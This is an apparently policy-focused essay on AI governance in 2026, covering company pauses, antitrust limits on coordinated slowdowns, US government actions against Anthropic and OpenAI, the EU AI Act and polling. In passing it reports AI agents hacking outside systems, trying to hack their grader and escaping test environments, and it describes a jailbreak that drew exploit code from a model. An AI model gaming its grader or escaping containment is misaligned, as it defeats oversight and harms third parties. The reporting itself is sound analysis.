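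Their point about honesty is a fair defence of Anthropic, but it doesn't support relying on such promises. Anthropic has argued for restraint at least as vocally as any of its competitors. Yet it gave up its most demanding promise before it had to forgo a single training run, partly because, by its own account, it expected to lose too much by keeping it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, within nine months, that it had met one of its new thresholds. The threshold is for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic based the claim on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

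Even earlier, once a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher, the old policy would have required Anthropic to make a case that the risks were acceptable. Version 3.0 only committed the company to pursue the relevant goals on its public safety roadmap, which it calls nonbinding. That version therefore did not require Anthropic to slow down when it met the threshold, but twenty days later the company announced that it was slowing down.

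### The pauses of 2026

Two frontier companies paused in 2026, though no law or agreement required it and nobody ever pauses in the simplest version of the race game.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. Kahn (2026) reported that in August the company described a two-week training pause after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a pause that covered more work. The company stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

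A company has selfish reasons to stop after an accident like this, even if its rivals carry on, because a second one would bring lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps a new law. OpenAI's pauses therefore show that a company will accept a delay of about two weeks to fix a visible problem of its own, but they are little evidence of whether it would stop because of a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

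Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the companies' temporary slowdowns that summer a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Fortune (2026). He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because no incident forced it. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January and will extend the delay if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. Constantin reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has already held up some launches. It moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety work, and more than 100 others, including some of the most senior, are now following. Together,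 these steps go further than good publicity alone would require.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, raising $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It announced the delay 11 days later. The timing was convenient in one way, because the news could no longer reduce the money raised, though it could still hurt the share price.

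The delay may set a company back much more than it postpones dangerous abilities. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, but Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that it postpones those abilities by a median of only two to three days. They think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

Most of it disappears because Anthropic has postponed one training run but is continuing its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods to use in the run that starts in January. Other companies are also continuing their work. The estimate comes from a forecasting model that involves a lot of guesswork, but its direction is hard to dispute.

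Judging the delay only by this number would be unfair, because Anthropic's stated aim was to protect the next model from theft and make it behave better. Six weeks of work by a larger safety team might do that even if dangerous abilities arrive almost as soon. Nobody outside the company can tell yet whether it has.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research raises the same problem. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants in law delays it by 126. In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". The waits achieve much less because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

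The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. He revised the second figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He imagines six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself in earnest. Even if every wait delayed progress by its full length, six would total 84 days.

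METR estimated that by the autumn Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the change. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Amodei published his call to slow down while METR was still collecting its data. The data end in October, so they can't show whether the later six-week delay made a difference. But even if all work had stopped during the delay, the company would have lost less than an eighth of a year, which is small compared with a doubling of speed.

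Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic adds to the pressure on everyone else by racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, which draws its rivals into both races. In the game, each company's decision to race gives the other a reason to race too, however good its intentions are. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Under the old policy, a published threshold would have triggered a pause, but a pause now depends on what the company's leaders believe at the time.

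### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Both companies could escape the race game by signing a contract to hold back, with a penalty for breaking it, but competition law in the United States may forbid such a contract.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. Courts condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. An agreement to limit output is a classic example, because companies that produce less can usually charge more. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

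The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses further work on it. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the problem. Felstead compares three versions:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. This is fairly safe, because the companies haven't agreed to anything.
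- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still restricts what another can sell.
- The companies formally promise one another to pause. This carries the greatest risk.

A formal agreement between companies would deter cheating best, which makes it the most likely to work, but it also carries the greatest risk of being illegal. Companies need firm promises, notice of failed tests, verification and consequences for cheating, and all of these would help a court establish that competitors had made an agreement.

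A court might not accept the argument that the agreement makes people safer. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat an AI agreement more leniently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies.

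But a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court decides. If customers proved that an illegal pause had cost them $2 billion, the companies could owe three times that, $6 billion. State officials could also sue even if the federal government chose not to. In the game, holding back together is worth 2 more to each company than racing together. If the expected legal cost of an agreement is above 2, the companies are better off racing, even if they trust each other completely.

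Lawyers and competition experts disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

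Part of the disagreement is about what the companies want to do together. Agreeing on when to train or release a model keeps products off the market, but sharing information about attacks or methods for testing models doesn't. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. As Mills describes it, the bill would help with that kind of sharing but not with a joint pause. Amodei seems to draw a similar line, since he calls only "some forms of coordination" legally challenging.

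The government could give permission in several ways, which would affect the race quite differently.

| What the government does | What changes | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance | Companies learn when officials would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically | States and customers can still sue |
| Congress exempts agreed pauses from antitrust law | Companies can promise each other to pause, and write penalties into the contract | A company that doesn't sign can still race |
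| Congress orders companies to stop at a defined threshold | Companies that obey aren't conspiring, and those that don't can face a penalty | Congress has to choose the threshold, and developers abroad may not be covered |

An exemption suits people who want companies to lead, because the companies would still write the limit. The exemption would be enough if every frontier company preferred a joint slowdown and only the law prevented it. If even one company would rather race alone, Congress would have to order the slowdown by law. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

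An exemption could also protect an ordinary cartel. Suppose three leading companies agreed to delay a cheap new kind of model for a year, saying they needed the time for safety tests. They would keep selling their expensive models, and customers could not easily tell whether the tests really took a year. Felstead therefore wants any exemption to be narrow, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for collusion. Congress could, for instance, require an independent auditor to trigger each pause, publish the reason and set a date for it to end unless the danger remains.

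## Do governments use this power well?

Competition gives companies reasons to drop a costly limit, and a binding law would remove many of those reasons. But officials would still have to use the law sensibly, and most of the evidence on whether they do comes from 2026. That year the US government penalised one company for keeping a limit, forced two models off the market, got a third delayed and reportedly asked for a halt to some research. The European Commission gained broader formal powers over AI models but moved much more slowly.

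### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion to describe what happened next. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such wording. Anthropic refused on February 26.

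The department responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the dispute went to court:

- **March 3:** Hegseth determines that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk.
- **March 6:** The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.
- **March 26:** A federal judge in California temporarily blocks one version of the label.
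- **April 8:** An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other version.
- **August:** The California court finds the first version unlawful.
- **September 25:** The Washington court upholds the second version by two votes to one.

There were two versions because the department used two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that one label rests on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the other on section 4713 of Title 41. The rulings therefore don't formally conflict, but the judges saw the facts very differently. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that the California judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the label "unlawful retaliation". The majority in Washington thought the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk.

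The September ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

### Whose limit on military use?

The department's position, like much of the case for government, rests on accountability to voters. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Company limits also raise a practical worry, because "mass surveillance" has no sharp definition. A company that enforces such a term has to decide which operations it covers, perhaps in wartime and without knowing the secret reasons for them.

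Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse work it thinks wrong. The two prohibitions were already in its contract terms, so the department was asking to change the deal. "Any lawful use" may also permit more than it seems to, if Amodei is right that civil liberties law doesn't anticipate AI surveillance. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would barely limit it in practice, and the quarrel was mainly about who makes the final decision.

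Both principles can hold if the department buys from another supplier. A lawyer for Anthropic made this argument in court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and added that the government normally reserves such labels for companies from adversary countries. The department's best reply is that contractors also build Claude into what they sell to the military, so refusing to buy it directly would not keep it out. That is a decent reason to exclude Claude from defence work but a poor reason to go further, as President Trump did when, according to DW, he ordered federal agencies in general to halt their contracts with the company.

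The government wanted fewer limits in this dispute because it was the customer. People who want government to set limits on AI therefore need to specify which part of government. A legislature could write rules for autonomous weapons that bind the department and every supplier, so that neither Hegseth nor Amodei would make the final decision. But denying officials new powers over AI safety would not have prevented this dispute, because the department used purchasing laws.

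Anthropic could appeal, but the label stayed in force while it waited. The Washington court refused to suspend it in April, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a conflict, MeriTalk reports. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed on September 2, about three weeks before the same court decided whether the order was lawful.

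### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. On June 12 Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

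The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic complied but argued that the finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A day earlier, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic repeated that the government should have this power and use it through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but objected that the directive had not met this standard.

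Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried on the exploit could write it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

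If that is right, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers, because they could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government may have known of something worse. But the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders had to rely mainly on the company's account.

The US government had people who could have compared Fable with other models in a few days, but no rule required anyone to consult them before sending the letter. Anthropic had worked with the government before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the old and the new ones. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers considered both sets extraordinarily strong.

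The controls ended on June 30. In *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks forbidden requests. The classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

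### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress designed mainly for goods and technology that leave the country. It sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it.

The rule it cited covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered all foreign nationals. The letter also didn't say which military-intelligence use Fable made possible.

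The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But people who use Fable only receive answers to their questions and never see the model's weights or code. Officials have treated cloud computing, which works in a similar way, as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can use the answers for distillation, which is a real problem. The essay responds that people can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't count sharing that version with a foreigner as an export.

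The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The legal question therefore remains open, and officials could send a similar letter at any time.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department often sends such letters about chips for China, but had never used one so broadly. Some observers suspected that officials had singled Anthropic out because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. OpenAI's treatment two weeks later is evidence against this, although it was gentler than Anthropic's.

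### A request to OpenAI

In late June two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The stated reason was security. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to the Miami Herald.

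OpenAI agreed, but said publicly that this was not how it preferred to release models. After technical tests and talks with the company, the administration dropped the restrictions, and OpenAI planned a general release for July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying companies don't need permission.

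That is legally correct, but OpenAI had strong reasons to treat the request as an order. The government had just forced the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market overnight, and OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Order from the Commerce Department | Request from two White House offices |
| Legal basis | Export controls | None cited |
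| Public criteria | None | None; officials were still writing standards |
| Way to appeal | A lawsuit, which would probably have outlasted the order | None, because there was no order |
| Duration | 18 days | About two weeks |

The criteria were not public in either case, and companies could not get a useful ruling in time. The president's allies were also divided. David Sacks warned that the United States would depart from its strategy of favouring innovation "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Without written criteria, a dispute like this can decide whether a model goes on sale, even if the model has not changed.

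### What a public standard could look like

Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed on when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. Anthropic suspects that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness, there would be hardly any new models. Some people might welcome that, but no official had announced it as the policy.

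After the order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

1. **Capability gain:** how much it adds to what people can do with other available tools, including weaker models.
2. **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. **Ease of use:** how little skill and effort a person needs to turn it into an attack.
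4. **Discoverability:** how easily other people can find the technique.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria, because weaker models could do the same things and it opened up only a narrow kind of task. It might score higher on ease, since it essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. A regulator could, for example, recall a model only if a technique scored high on capability gain. The companies wrote this draft, so a government shouldn't simply adopt it. But even an imperfect public scale would have given Anthropic and the Commerce Department something specific to argue about on June 12.

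### The cryptography request

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. On December 3 *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency also wanted any further work to stay with a small team that coordinates with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). None of the reports mentions a legal order, so this too seems to have been a request.

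The companies had started the process themselves. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. VandeHei couldn't establish whether every company paused.

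On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and consulted the government on what to disclose. They said they would not publish their methods. The statement does not mention a request or announce a pause. The companies defended the research by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from finding the same flaws.

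Three days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The public therefore has two detailed press accounts, the NSA's denial, and a statement in which the companies avoid the question.

There was a reasonable case for a pause. A weakness in widely used encryption is more dangerous before banks and governments have replaced the system, so a delay of a few months could prevent real harm. The companies reasonably reply that a pause by two of them doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory. Which argument is stronger depends on how far ahead the two companies are. A pause does little harm to defenders if rivals are years behind, but uses up much of their warning time if rivals are a few months behind.

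The NSA knows more about this subject than almost anyone, so Hayek's complaint that regulators know too little doesn't apply well here. The NSA's incentives are a bigger concern, because an agency that breaks codes can benefit from flaws that stay secret. In 2014 the US standards agency withdrew its recommendation of a random-number generator after reports that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. To its credit, the NSA warned the public this time instead of keeping the flaws secret.

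The warnings were confusing. On December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies it found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The two aren't strictly contradictory, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but a bank deciding how fast to act would have wanted one message.

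VandeHei also reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He thinks this is smart and proactive, and it may well be. Some of the evidence has to stay secret. But if officials have blocked models without telling anyone, nobody outside the government can judge whether they blocked the right ones, or whether they treated a company that had annoyed the president the same as any other.

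### Europe's five years

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. The law entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for the makers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

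By then both OpenAI and Anthropic were having accidents that such a law might address. Both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

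By then, OpenAI had already paused training twice and rebuilt some of its controls. An investigation can still be useful, because a company may repair its own system badly, and its rivals have no duty to learn from it. But the Commission may find that it has no case. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests of models that aren't yet on the market. If they are right, the law that legislators spent five years on doesn't cover the accidents that worried people most in its first months of enforcement.

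In other respects the European process is much better than the American one. The Act and its code of practice set out companies' duties in advance. A company can answer the Commission's findings before the Commission fines it, and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The law also had effects before anybody enforced it. OpenAI wrote its governance framework in May partly to show how it met the European code. But the Commission hasn't yet had to make a hard decision about a frontier model under these powers, so its fairness is largely untested.

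### How fast governments and companies move

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5 | Order from the Commerce Department | 3 days |
| Order from the Commerce Department | End of the controls | 18 days |
| Release of Fable 5 | Anthropic has released Mythos 5.2 | 5 months at most |
| Pentagon's label | Ruling of the Washington appeals court | Almost 7 months |
| Proposal of the AI Act | Power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models | 5 years and 3 months |

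If a company improves its best model every five months, it will do so about a dozen times while a law like the AI Act goes from proposal to enforcement. Legislating a little faster wouldn't solve this, because even a law that took two years would have to deal with models nobody had seen when drafting began.

But the Commerce Department acted within three days, so governments aren't always slow. It was fast because it could stretch a power it already had, which is also why its order was so clumsy. The Commission's power was designed for AI, but that took years. The obvious remedy is to pass a law like the one Amodei proposes before the next emergency, so that an agency already has a suitable power. Passing that law would still take time, but each new model would no longer require a new law.

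### What government achieved

Despite these faults, the government achieved more than voluntary promises or the open letter of 2023, which didn't get a single AI company to pause. In June 2026, officials got the two leading rivals to hold back their best models. The delays were short and affected release much more than research, so they hardly slowed the race. But they show that a government can make competitors wait, even when one of them strongly disagrees.

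The order also led to some useful arrangements. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for joint research. Not all of this was new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for almost two years. The common scale for jailbreaks was new, and Anthropic writes that the events of June showed it was needed. The industry could have agreed on such a scale earlier but did so only after the government shut down one company's product.

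Government also had an advantage in the cryptography case. OpenAI and Anthropic could replace the encryption in their own systems, and they moved that work up from several years away to the first half of 2027, but they could not instruct the rest of the country. Federal agencies could publish official guidance for everyone, and people are more likely to trust an urgent warning from them than from a company that sells AI. The agencies could do this only because the companies had told them about the flaws, which is a good argument for requiring such reports by law.

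### Which safeguards fit which failure

Four safeguards come up in most proposals to let governments block models. The 2026 cases suggest that each would have helped with some failures but done little about others.

| Safeguard | Where it would have helped | Where it would have done little |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Fable: officials would have had to name a danger listed in the law | Pentagon: the department used purchasing law |
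| Published criteria | Fable and GPT-5.6: companies would have known what to fix | Cryptography: full details could help attackers |
| Quick appeal | Fable and the Pentagon's label | GPT-5.6 and cryptography: there was no order to appeal |
| Independent testers | Fable: they could have compared it with weaker models | Pentagon: the dispute was about who decides |

Independent testing would probably have helped most with the Fable order, because the dispute depended on a factual question that testers could answer. An appeal alone helps less, because even a fast court might take longer than 18 days, and judges tend to defer to officials who cite national security. An appeal works better if the order expires automatically, like the 14-day hold that a law could let evaluators impose. The agency would have to state its reason at the start, and persuade a judge with independent test results to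 extend the order. In June, this would have delayed the models for about as long as the government did, but Anthropic would have known the reason.

Some false alarms are acceptable if the danger is grave and each order is short. They are much less acceptable if officials never have to explain their orders, because officials then have no reason to get better at telling dangerous models from safe ones.

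None of the four safeguards covers an informal request. Even when officials could use a strict law, they will often prefer a friendly phone call, and a company that depends on their goodwill will usually agree. Congress could require officials to put any request to delay a model or stop research in writing and publish it within a few months. If publication would help attackers, the request could go to the congressional intelligence committees instead. A company could still cooperate, but officials would have to defend the request to someone outside the administration.

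## Can the public decide well and in time?

An official can delay an AI model with an informal request, without any voter knowing. People who want public agreement first would give voters a say before officials act. This assumes that the public has a view, can apply it to a difficult technical subject and can do so before the decision is made. Polls provide plenty of evidence on the first assumption. Evidence on the other two comes from about half a dozen organised consultations, most of which asked about something easier than a limit on frontier models.

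### What people want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press. In the survey, conducted on September 24–28, 2026, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said it was too fast.

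Most Americans also want more rules. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025. Among people who say they love the technology, 57% wanted more. A Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites found that 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place.

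In the Journal's poll, a pause got more support than regulation, even though a pause that binds every company would itself be a regulation. Some people may dislike the word "regulation" more than regulation itself. The pause question also covered data centers, so someone who objected only to a new data center nearby had a reason to say yes.

People can want more rules from a government they don't trust to write them. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten registered voters in May 2026 called federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent. In a separate poll from Fox News, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. In 2024, AI experts also wanted more regulation but doubted the government's ability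 to provide it.

### Who should set the rules?

Several polls have asked directly who should oversee AI, and the answers depend heavily on the options offered. In December 2025 a Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters to choose one overseer. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that the technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). But the three government options together got 61%, so the same result could support a headline that voters prefer industry or one that they prefer government by about two to one.

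*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports almost equal support for rules written by the government and rules written by companies working together. Few people wanted each company to write its own. Gallup let people choose more than one answer. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 adults in June who should have the final say when the government and a company disagree about safety. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI.

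| Poll and question | Government | Companies | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News: who should oversee AI (one choice) | 61% across three options | 28% | Not among the reported options |
| Gallup: who should create the rules (several choices) | 54% | 53% together, 16% each for itself | Not among the reported options |
| Gallup: who should test models before release (several choices) | 48% | 37% | 72% |
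| Verasight: who gets the final say | 49% | 16% | Not among the reported options |
| Navigator Research: most trusted to regulate (three choices) | 33% for a new federal agency | 21% | 48% |

Support for companies ranges from 16% to 53%. People may well be consistent, since someone can want companies to help write rules, experts to run the tests and government to settle disputes. That division of work would be fairly sensible and resembles the proposals for divided authority more than any plan that gives one party full control. The 53% in Gallup's poll is weak evidence that people trust companies. In another Gallup survey, conducted with Bentley University, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, Semafor reported.

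Voters' answers also depend on how a poll describes the regulator. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI. In the Fox News poll, less than a quarter chose Congress, which would have to create such an agency.

### From "too fast" to a particular limit

People who think AI is moving too fast can have different reasons. When Navigator Research asked Americans for their top two concerns, 44% chose safety and security, 35% the economy and 35% effects on society, such as fake content and students who fail to learn. A rule that blocks models that help make biological weapons would not address the concerns of someone worried about losing a job.

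Suppose 64 out of 100 voters say AI is moving too fast. Of these, 26 mainly want safety tests, 20 mainly want protection for workers and 18 mainly want fewer data centers. A clear majority then wants a slower pace, but no policy is the main demand of more than 26 voters. The 64 might all support one another's policies, but asking only about speed wouldn't show whether they do.

Poll questions about specific rules do show broad support for reviewing AI systems before release. In Verasight's June poll, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters the same month. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that 68% favoured a formal government review before wide release, including 64% of Republicans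 and 76% of Democrats.

People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding proposals when an interviewer mentions no downsides, so the 89% figure probably overstates support. But some surveys that asked tougher questions also found support. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters had to choose between policies, and mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority chose stricter regulation despite a warning in the question that China might take the lead.

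In a Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have said both (80 + 79 − 100). These goals may conflict, and a politician who has to choose between them can't tell from these figures which one voters would rather keep, though Swartz's survey suggests it is caution.

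Support for a pause also depends on what people think would stop. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed were in favour and 16% were opposed. The wording made it easier to agree, because the question opened with the fact that some experts had proposed the pause and described it as a temporary one on systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks", until stronger regulations are in place. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a July report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% rejected the idea that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits.

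Polling on data centers gives the clearest measurement of how much wording can matter. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that America must build data centers to compete with China. A reply about protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their share had a net score of +44, while one about slowing or stopping "rampant" construction had +4. Both replies make several of the same complaints about cost and the environment, but the demand for a halt and the harsher language around it lowered the net score by 40 points.

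Americans broadly agree that somebody independent should test the most powerful models, and that government should be able to block a dangerous one. The polls don't show how dangerous a model must be before people want it blocked. Verasight's question used the phrase "found to pose a risk", which could describe every model on sale, and no pollster asked whether a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to block one. Developers, evaluators and officials disagree most about where to set that threshold.

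### Other countries

The Ipsos AI Monitor covers 32 countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more excited about AI and more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. A worldwide vote on slowing AI development could therefore go differently from an American one. But people can be nervous about AI without wanting to limit it, and many of those who told Ipsos they were nervous also said they were excited.

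Trust in government also differs between countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. A median of 55% said they did, but in the United States 44% did and 47% did not, according to Futurism. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most trusting of their own governments on AI. An argument for bypassing government might persuade many Americans but would probably seem strange to people in Singapore.

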